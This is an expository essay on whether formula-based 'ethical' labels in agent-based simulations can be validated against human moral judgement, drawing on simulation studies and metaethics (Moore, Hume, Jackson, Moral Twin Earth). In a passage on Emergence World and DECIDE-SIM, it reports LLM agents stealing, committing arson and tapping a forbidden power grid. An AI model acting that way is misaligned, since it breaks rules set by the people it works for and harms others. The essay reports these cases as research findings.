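# Can mathematically defined "ethical" actions in a simulated society be validated against human moral judgement?

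## How simulated societies label actions as ethical

An agent-based simulation is a computer program in which many simple decision-makers, called agents, interact according to rules, so that researchers can observe patterns across a whole society. Thomas Schelling described one of the first in social science in a 1978 book. His agents' only preference was to avoid being an extreme minority in their own neighbourhood, yet two mixed populations drifted into separate districts, which no agent had set out to create (Lasquety-Reyes, 2023, *Computer Simulations of Ethics*). Schelling's model tracked where the agents lived but did not label the resulting segregation as ethical or unethical.

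In other simulations, the programmer writes a rule or formula that gives each action an ethical label, such as "ethical", "good" or "unethical". The action might be giving away food or taking someone else's. One label often covers a whole action category, which is a type of action, such as "donate", that the simulation treats the same way in all circumstances. Whether these labels match human moral judgement (people's own verdicts on whether an act is right, wrong, good or blameworthy) and what a match would prove are separate questions.

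Researchers build these societies so that they can experiment on them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to implement a candidate intervention as a change to the simulated platform and measure its large-scale effect over many runs. Researchers have used AgentSociety, a simulation with language models as its agents, to study polarisation, universal basic income and hurricanes in this way. When the actions carry ethical labels, the same method produces findings such as "ethical agents end up richer". Readers will take such a finding to be about ethics, which is correct only if the label roughly matches what people mean by "ethical".

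Verifying a system means checking that it does what its specification says. Validating it means checking that the specification captures what its designers intended. Suppose the specification says that a donation moves 20 units from giver to receiver and counts as ethical. A programmer can verify the transfer by running one donation and checking the two balances. A program that consistently labelled theft "ethical" would also pass verification if its specification required that label. Validation requires evidence from outside the program about whether people would consider the donation ethical.

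Research has tended to keep simulations and human moral judgements apart. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 49 papers on machines with some ethical theory built in. They excluded simulations of how ethics emerges, such as those that use an evolutionary algorithm "without any validation", and papers that list human judgements on ethical decisions without using the data in an implementation. Both exclusions were sensible for a survey of working systems, but together they illustrate the gap fairly well, because the excluded work consists of simulations that nobody has compared with people's judgements and judgements that nobody has put into a program.

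### By type, by consequence, by rule

A type label marks an action as good or bad by the kind of act it is, regardless of its consequences. Donating is always good, for example, and stealing is always bad. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) comes close to this with BridgeWorld, a small simulated world of islands and bridges. An agent that falls into the water survives only if a passing agent rescues it, at the risk of falling in too. A hungry agent can beg another for food, and the other can help or ignore it. Most readers will take "rescue" and "give" to be the good options without considering who is drowning or how much food is left, and a type label leaves out the same details.

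In simulated societies, actions with moral names are usually just changes to numerical variables. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulate a prehistoric society of hunter-gatherers whose agents are language models with varying moral dispositions. An earlier version, *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), models robbery as an attempt to transfer health points that succeeds or fails by chance. The transfer is a behavioural proxy, an observable feature of behaviour that stands in for the moral property of interest. Its moral meaning comes from the word "rob", since nothing in the equations is moral.

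Some simulations label an action as ethical only after measuring its consequences. The clearest case is the 2010 book *Evolving Ethics*, by Mascaro, Korb, Nicholson and Woodberry, which Lasquety-Reyes credits as the first agent-based simulation of an ethical theory. Its agents move, eat, reproduce and pass on traits. The programmers measure welfare by one variable, "health", which covers both physical and psychological health. They run equal numbers of simulations with an act switched on and switched off, and they call the act good if total health is higher with it on. By this test, suicide and abortion were ethical in some extreme cases, when food was scarce, but rape was never ethical.

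The weak point is the inputs. The programmers decided that the victim of a rape loses 70 health units and the rapist gains 5, and Lasquety-Reyes asks why the loss should be 70 and not 100 or 150. Each rape therefore lowers the total by 65 units before any later effect, so running the simulation could reveal rather little about that act. The results on suicide and abortion depend more on what happens in the simulated world, such as how much food there is, but they also rest on values the programmers set.

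Switching a kind of act on or off for a whole run yields a verdict on that kind of act. *Evolving Ethics* also describes a finer method: forking the simulation at the moment of a particular act, letting the act happen in only one copy, and comparing the two. The paper sets this method aside because it is impractical and because the paper is more concerned with kinds of acts than with single ones. Lasquety-Reyes thinks forking is more faithful to act utilitarianism, the theory that each act is right or wrong according to the total welfare it produces, and that seems correct. Other designs use consequences to choose actions as well as to grade them. For example, Kremer-Herman (2024), in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, turns theories such as Bentham's utilitarianism into decision rules for the agents.

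A rule label comes from a predefined list. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) presents DECIDE-SIM, a survival game for language models in which agents can share resources, transfer power to one another or tap a forbidden grid. Before any agent acts, the scenario text states that the grid powers human hospitals and homes and that tapping it "is a major ethical violation." The program raises a variable named "cortisol" after a forbidden tap and one named "endorphin" after a helpful act.

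Emergence World, a 2026 simulation by the start-up Emergence AI, also uses a list of forbidden actions. According to *ИИ-агентам дали под управление симуляцию общества*, an article in the Russian magazine Afisha Daily that relays a Fortune report, the company ran five simulations planned for 15 days, each with ten agents and laws against theft, destruction of property and deception. The Claude agents committed no crimes and all survived, while the Grok agents committed 183 and died out in four days. *Elszabadult az MI* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, adds that the agents needed energy for their tasks, and that the system let them earn it peacefully but also let them steal or commit arson.

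Rule and consequence labels would very likely disagree about the other two single-model societies. The GPT-5 Mini agents committed only two crimes, but they neglected their own survival and were all dead within seven days. The Gemini agents committed 683 crimes, and their simulation lasted the full 15 days. The GPT-5 Mini society was far more ethical by the rule label, but a consequence label that counted survival would very likely rank the Gemini society higher. These are press accounts of single runs, so they are weak evidence about the models, but the disagreement between the labels does not depend on how typical the runs were.

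Labels can also come in degrees. *AI-Assisted Ethics?* (2023), on the ethical assessment of assistive technologies, proposes "ethical compliance quantification", which means computing numerical scores for how far simulated actions comply with a set of ethical values. Somebody still has to choose the values and the scale.

The three kinds of label correspond only loosely to the three families of ethical theory that Tolmeijer and colleagues use in their survey: consequence labels to consequentialism, rule labels to deontology (the ethics of duty), and type labels to virtue ethics. The formula in the code is definite, but naming the theory behind it takes interpretation. Lasquety-Reyes points out that nobody can act ethically by Kant's categorical imperative without knowing the principle and applying it deliberately, so a list of forbidden acts that a programmer imposes from outside is not yet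 Kantian. In virtue ethics, the person is judged before the act. Even specialists disagreed when two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the survey's papers by ethical theory, and after several rounds they still could not agree on four of them.

### Donate or steal: one model in full

*Ethics, Prosperity, and Society* (Hegde, Agarwal and Rao, 2020) uses both a type label and a consequence label. It reports all its settings, so readers can trace a label from its definition to the main result.

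The agents sit on a grid, and each can interact with the agents in the eight cells around it. Each agent has a stock of resource that starts at 100 and is meant to represent its prosperity. It also holds an opinion of every other agent, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and is meant to represent perceived ethicality. An agent's reputation is all other agents' average opinion of it.

In each iteration every agent picks a neighbour at random, and most of the time the two play a continuous prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma two players each cooperate or defect; each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The continuous version lets each player choose a level of cooperation, c, anywhere from 0 (full defection) to 1 (full cooperation). With levels c₀ and c₁, the first player receives

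p₀ = R·c₀c₁ + S·c₀(1 − c₁) + T·(1 − c₀)c₁ + P·(1 − c₀)(1 − c₁).

R is the payoff when both players cooperate, S the payoff for cooperating with a defector, T the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, and P the payoff when both defect. Hegde and colleagues use α = 5 and β = 2, and set R = α − β = 3, S = −β = −2, T = α = 5 and P = 0. The long expression then simplifies to p₀ = 5c₁ − 2c₀, so a player who cooperates fully loses 2 units and gives the partner 5. The pair's joint payoff is s = 3(c₀ + c₁).

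With probability θ = 0.05, an agent has what the authors call a moral interaction instead of playing the game. It either donates 20 units to a neighbour or steals them from one, and the neighbour makes no move. The authors require the amount to exceed the largest game payoff, 5, so that the choice has high stakes. News of the act then reaches 80 per cent of the population.

The ethical evaluation happens in the opinion updates. After a game, each player revises its opinion of the other by the sum of two amounts (equation 3 in the paper):

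- plus 0.004 if the other's cooperation level was above 0.5, and minus 0.004 otherwise;
- plus 0.002 if the joint payoff s was above 0, and minus 0.002 otherwise.

Hegde and colleagues present the 0.004 as virtue ethics' contribution and the 0.002 as utilitarianism's. At these settings, the utilitarian term is close to a constant bonus. It depends on whether s is above zero, and since s equals 3(c₀ + c₁), that test fails only when both players defect completely. In practice, an agent gains 0.006 for cooperating above the halfway mark and loses 0.002 for falling short of it.

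After a moral interaction, the target and everyone who hears the news revise their opinion of the actor (equation 4), adding 0.01 for a donation and subtracting 0.03 for a theft. The label here depends only on the type of action. The paper's stated reason is that a moral interaction does not change global utility, defined as the sum of everyone's resource, since twenty units move from one agent to another. By the paper's own consequence test, then, a gift to a destitute neighbour and a theft from that neighbour both score zero, and only the type label distinguishes them.

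The last part of the model is the "virtue agent", which has a fixed level of ethics, ε, the probability that it will donate rather than steal in a moral interaction. An agent with ε = 0.9 steals one time in ten. Lasquety-Reyes suggests modelling virtues in general this way; for example, an agent with a justice value of 70 per cent would act justly in about 70 per cent of the relevant cases. A virtue agent computes (opinion + 1)/(resource + 1) for each neighbour, then donates to the neighbour with the highest value or steals from the one with the lowest. The numerator varies only between 1 and 2, while resources run into the thousands, so agents mostly donate to the poor and steal from the rich. People may not judge stealing from the rich as harshly as other theft.

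In the game, a virtue agent sets its cooperation level to its neighbours' average opinion of its partner, giving more weight to neighbours it thinks well of. Agents with good reputations therefore receive more cooperation.

The main experiment put 250 virtue agents on the grid, in equal groups with ε from 0.1 to 0.9. The less ethical agents, those with lower ε, were richer at first but much poorer later. A calculation from the settings explains why. In each moral interaction, an agent with ε = 0.1 gains an average of 16 units from its own action, while an agent with ε = 0.9 loses 16. But at the default settings, the same interaction lowers the first agent's standing by an average of 0.026 among those who hear of it, and raises the second's by 0.006. Partners cooperate more with agents of higher standing, and a partner's full cooperation is worth 5 units in every game.

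In simulations by Hegde and colleagues, ethical agents overtook unethical ones sooner when opinion reacted more strongly to donations and thefts. This happened at iteration 165 when opinion changed by 0.006 for a donation and 0.008 for a theft, at iteration 88 with changes of 0.01 and 0.03, and at iteration 54 with changes of 0.02 and 0.05. In a larger run with 550 agents, resource after 1,500 iterations rose steeply with ε.

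They also varied which of the two reactions was larger. When theft lowered reputation more than donation raised it, which they call negativity bias, resources and reputation rose most steeply with ethicality among agents that were already highly ethical. When the sizes were swapped, the steepest rise was among unethical agents, who then had the most to gain by improving. This too follows largely from the settings. If one ignores the small changes after games, moral interactions improve an agent's standing only when ε exceeds ωt/(ωd + ωt), where ωd and ωt are the opinion changes for a donation and a theft. The threshold is 0.75 when ωd is 0.01 and ωt is 0.03, and 0.25 when the values are swapped. The paper suggests from this result that rewarding good deeds may give people a stronger incentive to be ethical than punishing bad ones.

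In societies where 90 of 100 agents had an ε of 0.1 or 0.2, total resource was also higher the more ethical the remaining ten were. A donation adds nothing to the total directly, but it raises the donor's reputation, which increases cooperation, and cooperation adds to the total.

So which of these numbers come from people? The default settings are below, with what the authors cite in support.

| Setting | Value | Support cited from outside the model |
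|---|---|---|
| Benefit and cost of cooperation (α, β) | 5 and 2 | none for the values |
| Chance of a moral interaction (θ) | 0.05 | a book on ethical choices, for the chance being small |
| Share of agents who hear of it (γ) | 0.8 | none |
| Units donated or stolen (δd, δt) | 20 and 20 | none |
| Opinion change after donation, theft (ωd, ωt) | +0.01 and −0.03 | a psychology review, for theft weighing more |
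| Opinion change after a game, for cooperation and for joint payoff (ωv, ωu) | 0.004 and 0.002 | none |
| Thresholds for cooperation and for joint payoff (λv, λu) | 0.5 and 0 | none |

The designers chose every value. In their psychology review, Roy Baumeister and colleagues argue that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones, which supports making the penalty for theft larger than the reward for donation, but not a ratio of three to one. The crossing iterations of 165, 88 and 54 measure only how the program behaves.

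Hegde and colleagues report that their results held across different parameters and random seeds, a robustness check that is part of verification. To support the label itself, they appeal to the intuition that an ethical agent would rather help its neighbours than cheat them. They also expect a tit-for-tat player, which opens by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, to be more ethical than a "suspicious" tit-for-tat player, which opens by defecting, and they note that the reputations in the simulation match this expectation. I expect most people would share both intuitions, but the paper reports no human ratings. Even if people agree about a plain gift and a plain theft, they may disagree about the many cases in between that the category "donate" also covers.

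### A village, a vaccine and clean water

Suppose an invented village has a nurse, a farmer, a child and an elder. Each has a level of welfare, and the village's welfare, W, is the sum of the four. The program labels an act ethical if W is higher with the act than without it, all else being equal. Two acts are available, with numbers made up for illustration. In "provide vaccine", the nurse gives up 1 unit of welfare in time and trouble, and the child gains 5. In "provide clean water", the farmer gives up 2 units to fetch the water, and the other three gain 2 each.

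| | Nurse | Farmer | Child | Elder | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither act | 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 28 |
| Provide vaccine | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| Provide clean water | 12 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 32 |

Both acts raise W by 4, so both earn the label, and by the same margin.

The words "with the act than without it" matter because other events can also change W. Suppose a bad harvest costs every villager 3 units whatever the nurse does. W then falls from 28 to 16 without the vaccine and to 20 with it. A program that compared the village before and after would calculate a fall of 8 and not label the act ethical, although the vaccine still adds 4 to W. Comparing two copies of the same village, as in the forking method, avoids this error.

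No published simulation appears to label these two acts ethical by such a formula, but its parts have all been published. Hegde and colleagues add up resources across a society, and *Evolving Ethics* compares totals with and without an act. The village's omissions are also typical. The formula would still label the vaccination ethical if the nurse gave it for pay or by mistake, as long as the numbers stayed the same, but not if the child turned out to be immune already, because W would then drop to 27.

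Anyone can verify the village by adding up the rows, but validating it means asking people whether they would call the labelled acts ethical, and why. Under the formula, both acts are ethical only because 32 is more than 28. Someone might instead praise the nurse because the child was the worst off of the four, or because the nurse gave something up for another person, and neither fact appears in W.

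## What a definition can settle about what is ethical

In the invented village, an act is ethical if it raises W, the villagers' total welfare. Suppose the farmer takes the child's supper. The child loses 3 units of welfare and the farmer, hungry after a day's work, gains 4. W rises from 28 to 29, so the act is ethical by this definition, although most people would presumably call it wrong. Whether this is a problem depends on whether the programmer meant the definition as a stipulation, an explication or a measurement.

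### Stipulation, explication and measurement

A programmer who stipulates that "ethical" means "raises W" in this program is choosing a name, and could have chosen "blue" instead. G. E. Moore calls this an "arbitrary verbal definition" in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He distinguishes it from a report of how most people use a word and from an analysis of the thing the word stands for. He thought "good" was indefinable only in the last sense.

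A stipulated definition cannot be wrong. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) illustrates this with the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified true belief and yet, most philosophers feel, does not know. For example, someone might read the correct time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. LaCroix points out that if all epistemologists defined knowledge as justified true belief and held to it rigidly, Gettier's cases would not refute them, because the person would know by definition. In the same way, the stolen supper is not a counterexample if "ethical" only means "raises W".

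No evidence can count for a definition that no evidence could count against, so a stipulated definition can't be validated. People can still object that the name is misleading, or that the code miscalculates W, which is a verification problem. To check whether a paper's label is really a stipulation, a reader can replace "ethical" with "W-raising" throughout. "Ethical agents end up richer" then becomes "agents that raise W end up richer", which may be true and even useful, but few people would consider it a finding about ethics.

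Explication is more ambitious. In a 1950 passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described it as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". He called the vague concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. *What is Logical about the Logical Interpretation of Probability?* gives the example of replacing "heavy" with weight in kilograms.

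Carnap judged an explication by its similarity to the old concept, its exactness, its fruitfulness and its simplicity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, similarity ensures that the new concept still fits the context in which people needed the old one, and the other three ensure that the replacement is worth making. Fruitfulness comes in degrees, and the new concept should be more fruitful than the old one. Simplicity matters only when choosing between candidates that satisfy the other criteria.

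"Raises W" does very well on exactness and simplicity, since the whole calculation is two sums and a comparison. Its fruitfulness depends on what researchers can discover with it, for example whether W-raising acts spread through a population. The stolen supper counts against its similarity to the everyday concept, but perhaps not decisively, because Carnap did not require a perfect match. One of his own examples was the zoologists' replacement for the everyday concept "fish", which was better because it excluded whales. A defender of W could argue that the supper is a similar case, where everyday usage should change. If there are too many such cases, though, the definition is open to P. F. Strawson's general objection to Carnap's method, that it changes the subject. Finding out how many there are requires knowing which acts people call ethical, and the definition does not contain that information.

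If W is read as a measurement, a rise in W indicates something else, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer indicates temperature. Such an indicator can be wrong, and the stolen supper looks like a false reading. How well a measure captures the concept it is named after is called its construct validity. A measurement also needs a definite target. LaCroix criticises researchers who score the decisions of self-driving cars against survey answers about unavoidable crashes, and who often present the score as a measure of how ethical a decision is. The score measures how closely the decision agrees with people's opinions on average, which leaves open whether human judgement is the right standard.

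Simulation researchers rarely state which of the three readings they intend. Hegde and colleagues defended their label by appealing to intuition, which would be irrelevant if the label were only a name. The risk is that researchers switch readings, treating the label as a stipulation when asked for evidence and as a measurement when they announce what the simulation has shown about ethics.

### From "is" to "ought"

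David Hume complained about a similar switch in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He observed that writers on morality reason for a while about what is and is not the case, and then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought" or "ought not". Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he asked them to explain it and to show how it could follow from relations that are "entirely different from it".

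Applied to the village, the inference he objected to looks like this:

1. W is 32 if the nurse vaccinates the child, and 28 otherwise.
2. Therefore, the nurse ought to vaccinate the child.

The conclusion does not follow. It would follow with the added premise that people ought to do whatever raises W, but that premise already contains an "ought", and running the program cannot establish it.

The programmer might use the definition as the missing premise and argue that vaccinating the child is ethical because it raises W and acts that raise W are ethical. This argument is valid, but if "ethical" is defined as "raises W", the conclusion only repeats that vaccinating the child raises W. The conclusion bears on what the nurse ought to do only if "ethical" has its everyday meaning, and then the claim that acts that raise W are ethical is no longer true by definition and needs support.

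Earlier in the same section, Hume argues that morality cannot consist in relations between things. He imagines an oak whose seed grows into a sapling that overtops and destroys it. The sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderer to the parent he kills, yet nobody thinks the sapling guilty. To the objection that a tree has no will, Hume replies that the murderer's will is only a different cause of the same relation. That reply is debatable for murder, since most people think the will matters a great deal, but it is right for W. A shower of rain that gives each of the four villagers 1 unit also raises W from 28 to 32. The only reason the rain isn't labelled "ethical" is that the programmer chose to label only acts.

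Hume's argument allows for a formula that predicts moral judgements. Hume held that someone who examines a wilful murder finds its vice only by noticing their own feeling of disapproval, not in any fact about the act. If he is right, which acts arouse that feeling is an empirical question about people, and we can test a formula by comparing its predictions with what people feel.

### Moore's open question

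Hume's point concerns inferences. Moore argued that the definition itself is mistaken if anyone offers it as an account of what "good" means. His example is the proposal that to be good is to be something "which we desire to desire". One can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire a thing, and the question makes perfect sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes, the same argument works for other moral concepts: "it maximizes pleasure, but is it right?" is an open question too. For the village label, it runs as follows:

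1. If "ethical" meant the same as "raises W", then asking "This act raises W, but is it ethical?" would be the same as asking "This act raises W, but does it raise W?"
2. Anyone who understands the second question knows that the answer is yes.
3. People who understand the first question can still sensibly wonder about the answer, as they might when the farmer takes the supper.
4. So "ethical" does not mean the same as "raises W".
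5. So being ethical is not the same property as raising W.

The argument applies to the claim that the formula captures what people already mean by "ethical". It doesn't apply to stipulated definitions, since Moore allowed anyone to define a word as they chose. He also grants that what we desire to desire may always be good, although he doubts it. He insists only that being good and being something we desire to desire are different notions. By the same reasoning, the acts that raise W could be exactly the ethical acts, even if "ethical" and "raises W" don't mean the same thing.

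One reply is that the argument would rule out too much. If a correct analysis of a concept must mean the same as the concept, then by Moore's reasoning nobody who understood both could sensibly doubt the analysis, so no correct analysis could teach anyone anything new. Philosophers call this the paradox of analysis. The usual solution is that people can use a concept competently without being able to state the rule they follow. English speakers say "a lovely little old house", not "an old little lovely house", yet most of them could not state the rule for ordering adjectives. *Moral Kombat* (Elliott and Isserow, 2024) makes the same comparison between people's moral outlook and their tacit grasp of grammar, which may involve complicated principles they are not aware of. If so, a question can feel open even though the concept settles it, and step 4 does not follow from step 3.

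This reply shows that people could mean "raises W" by "ethical" even though the question seems open to them, but it gives no reason to believe that they do. Linguists check a proposed rule for adjectives against what speakers accept and reject, and W would need the same check.

Another reply is that the meanings do differ, but the last step does not follow. Before modern chemistry, someone could understand the word "water" and still wonder whether water was H₂O, so the question was open even though water is H₂O. Soames (2015) explains that Moore overlooked this possibility because he assumed that defining a predicate means defining the property it expresses. Without that assumption, "ethical" and "raises W" could differ in meaning and still pick out the same property, as "water" and "H₂O" pick out the same substance.

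Chemists needed evidence to identify water with H₂O, and we would need evidence to identify being ethical with raising W. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) summarises one proposal, that "right" refers to whatever natural property of actions causally regulates our practices of praise and blame. If people praise acts because those acts maximise happiness, then "right" refers to maximising happiness. On this proposal, the evidence would have to come from studying what people praise and why.

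### Jackson's analytic naturalism

Frank Jackson's reply to Moore is that moral words do have a definition in non-moral terms, but a very long one. Philosophers call this view analytic naturalism. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, start from "folk morality", the theory implicit in how ordinary people think about right and wrong. It has three kinds of clause:

- Input clauses go from non-moral descriptions to moral ones, such as "killing is typically wrong".
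- Internal role clauses connect moral claims with each other, such as "what is best is always permissible".
- Output clauses connect moral belief with behaviour. For example, people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

To define "right", Jackson and Pettit write all the clauses as one long sentence, T, and replace each moral word in it with a variable. The definition is then

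y is right if and only if (∃x₁) … (∃xₙ) [y has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ)],

where xᵢ is the variable that replaced "rightness". In words, an act is right if it has whichever property fills the "rightness" place in folk morality. No moral word remains on the right-hand side. A detective does something similar in defining "the culprit" as whoever broke the window, took the ring and left through the garden. The definition is complete before anyone knows who the culprit is, which also explains why "Is it the gardener?" is an open question.

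"Raises W" is then a candidate for the role, and Jackson and Pettit describe what would vindicate such a candidate. Suppose utilitarians convinced us, after careful thought, that it is sometimes right to punish the innocent and that we must always do what is best. Suppose they also showed that believing an act maximises expected happiness motivates people in the way a moral belief should. Utilitarianism would then have won the debate. Jackson and Pettit concede that some utilitarians seem to offer a "revisionary stipulation", but observe that those writers also defend it by arguing that its implications are acceptable on reflection.

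By this standard, the village label does badly as it stands, because folk morality surely has an input clause against taking a hungry child's food. The label also fits the output clauses poorly, since few people who learned that taking the supper raises W by 1 would feel any pull to take it. On Jackson and Pettit's account, another formula could do better, and so could W if its defenders could explain such cases away. Jackson and Pettit doubt that experiments can decide whether utilitarianism is true, though experiments may show how popular it is. Even so, their test is whether a formula fits considered judgements, and writing down a definition is not enough to pass it.

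### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons reply to both the water comparison and Jackson's naturalism by adapting a thought experiment from Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a compound other than H₂O. When the inhabitants say "water", they refer to XYZ. If a visitor from Earth says "water is H₂O" and a local denies it, they do not disagree, because they are talking about different liquids.

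In Elliott and Isserow's account of Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "obligatory" much as we do. They apply the words to matters of well-being, usually act on the judgements they make with them, and treat those judgements as especially important. But their folk morality differs from ours, which might be broadly consequentialist, for example, while theirs is more concerned with duties. If a naturalist theory ties the meaning of "obligatory" to each community's own morality, then an Earthling who says "giving to charity is obligatory" and a Twin Earthling who denies it can both be correct. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly wrong, because the two really disagree. They conclude that the words must have the same meaning in both places, and that naturalism gives the wrong account of that meaning.

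For a small version using the village, suppose that a neighbouring village uses "ethical" for acts that raise the welfare of its worst-off member. Applied to the same four people, the two definitions agree about the vaccine and the clean water, since each act raises both W and the lowest welfare level, which goes from 4 to 6. They disagree about the supper, which raises W to 29 but lowers the welfare of the child, already the worst off, from 4 to 1. If "ethical" in each village means only what that village's formula defines, then a villager from one can call the supper ethical, a villager from the other can call it unethical, and both are right. Yet if both villages use the word to decide what to do, the two villagers surely have something to argue about.

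Elliott and Isserow answer that people can disagree without meaning the same thing by their words, because disagreement is a conflict between beliefs. In one of their examples, two people know that a match will start when it next rains. One sees storm clouds to the east and says the match will begin soon. The other replies that the wind is blowing from the west. Both statements can be true, but the speakers disagree about when the match will start. Likewise, the Earthling believes there are usually especially weighty reasons, beyond self-interest, to give to charity, and the Twin Earthling believes there are not. They can hold those beliefs about reasons even if they mean different things by "obligatory".

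Other naturalists accept that the speakers do not disagree. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses this response. Jorn Sonderholm has argued that our intuitions about the case are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons reply to him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Jackson and Pettit add that any theory of moral language must leave open the empirical question of whether two people mean the same thing by "morally right".

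Elliott and Isserow's answer seems convincing, but it applies only to labels that people connect with reasons and action. They grant that the dispute would look merely verbal if the Twin Earthlings used "right" only for vigorous exercise. They also say that Moral Twin Earth would worry them if "obligatory" were just a label for an arbitrary collection of actions. A stipulated label in a simulation is much closer to that kind of label. If one program labels the supper "ethical" and another labels it "unethical", each according to its own formula, the two labels do not contradict each other.

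### Normative content

When people call an act ethical, they claim that there is reason to do it or to approve of it. The stipulated label lacks this normative content. A label lacks such content if someone can accept that the label applies to an act and still sensibly ask whether there is reason to do the act.

With the stipulated label, a villager can check the sums, agree that taking the supper raises W, and still sensibly ask whether that gives the farmer any reason to take it. The question is much stranger with the everyday word. Someone who says "I agree that it would be the ethical thing to do, but is there any reason to do it?" seems either not to mean the first half or to be asking something else, such as whether they would benefit. People do sensibly ask whether they have enough reason to act ethically when it would require a great sacrifice, but they are then assuming that they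 have some reason.

The test concerns reasons, not motivation. Hume remarks that it is one thing to know virtue and another "to conform the will to it". A person can admit that there is reason to give to charity and still not give. Conversely, a programmer can make agents pursue W in every run without giving anyone a reason to raise W.

A word's normative content also does not depend on whether people apply it to the right acts. In the survival game DECIDE-SIM, the scenario text describes tapping the forbidden grid as a major ethical violation. Those are everyday words, and a reader who accepts the description accepts that there is reason not to tap the grid. If the designers had described sharing food in the same words, the words would have had the same normative content, but the description would have been wrong.

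### What remains open

A definition of "ethical" is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the label matches human moral judgement. The programmer could have defined it as "raises the welfare of the worst-off villager" or even "lowers W", and either definition would have been just as true of its own program. At most, the choice of formula is evidence of one person's judgement, that of the programmer who found it plausible.

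A formula might still pick out exactly the ethical actions, since Moore himself allows that two different notions might apply to exactly the same things. There is also reason to think that such a formula exists. Jackson and Pettit point out that nearly everyone accepts that two actions exactly alike in all non-ethical respects must be alike ethically too. If so, a complete non-ethical description of an action fixes its ethical status, and in principle a function maps the description to the status, although it may be too complicated for anyone to write down.

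W depends on very little of that description. Suppose the nurse takes medicine meant for the child, so that the child loses 2 units and the nurse gains 6. W rises to 32, as it does when the nurse vaccinates the child. Any formula whose only input is the total must give both acts the same label. A formula that also used each villager's welfare, or the nurse's intention, could label them differently.

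## What proofs and simulation runs can show

Researchers can check an ethical label in two ways without asking for anyone's opinion. They can prove that an agent always acts as the definition requires, which is a strict form of verification, or they can simulate a whole society of such agents and see how it fares. Simulation runs are harder to classify, because a thriving society can look like evidence that its "ethical" agents really were ethical.

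### Proving that an agent keeps to its specification

A model checker is a program that takes a description of a system and a property the system should have, then checks every state the system can reach. If the property fails, the checker reports the steps that led to the failure. If it checks every state and finds no failure, it has proved the property for the system as described.

The invented village is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the nurse follows the rule "if there is vaccine in stock, vaccinate the child", and the specification requires that she never lower W, the villagers' total welfare. Two facts can vary, which gives four starting states, each with a W of 28.

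| Vaccine in stock | Child already immune | What the nurse does | W afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing | 28 |
| No | Yes | Nothing | 28 |
| Yes | No | Vaccinates | 32 |
| Yes | Yes | Vaccinates | 27 |

The last row violates the specification because the vaccine is wasted. The programmer therefore adds the condition that the nurse vaccinates only if the child is not immune. The nurse now does nothing in the last state, W stays at 28, and the proof succeeds. Test runs might never have included an immune child, but an exhaustive search has to include one because it covers every state.

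The farmer's rule, "if hungry, take the child's supper", passes the same check because it raises W. The proof would contain no error, since the specification permits taking the supper.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*, applied model checking to a more realistic case, an agent that controls an unmanned aircraft. The agent chooses among plans using explicit beliefs and goals, so its decisions can be inspected. Its designers also give it an ethical policy, which ranks principles by how serious it is to violate them. For example, harming a person might rank as worse than damaging property. When every available plan violates some principle, the agent picks the plan with the least serious violation. Dennis and colleagues showed by model checking that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available, according to its beliefs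 and policy.

An aircraft that wrongly believes a field is empty can land on people without violating the verified requirement. And if the designers had ranked property above people, the checker would have confirmed just as rigorously that the aircraft spares property. The proof assumes the ranking, so it can't show that the ranking is right.

Agents that learn need a different kind of proof, because nobody writes their plans in advance. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually settles on a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar asked how to set the rewards so that the agent's best policy is certain to be ethical. In their example, an agent on its way somewhere finds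 rubbish in its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, possibly at someone else, or take the time to carry it to a bin.

The agent gets an individual reward for reaching its destination. It also gets an ethical reward, which subtracts points for violating norms and adds points for praiseworthy acts such as using the bin. A policy counts as ethical if it earns the highest ethical reward that any policy can earn. The agent itself learns from a single number:

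total reward = individual reward + w × ethical reward.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that there is always some weight w at which every policy that maximises the total is ethical in this sense, and gave an algorithm for finding such a weight. A small example with invented rewards shows how this works.

| Policy | Individual reward | Ethical reward | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
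| Never uses the bin | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Sometimes uses the bin | 8 | 6 | 11 | 14 |
| Always uses the bin | 5 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

At a weight of w = 0.5, the agent does best by using the bin only sometimes. If it switches from "sometimes" to "always", it loses 3 units of individual reward and gains 4 units of ethical reward, so "always" is better when 4w > 3, or w > 0.75. A finite environment has finitely many non-random policies, so a large enough weight always exists.

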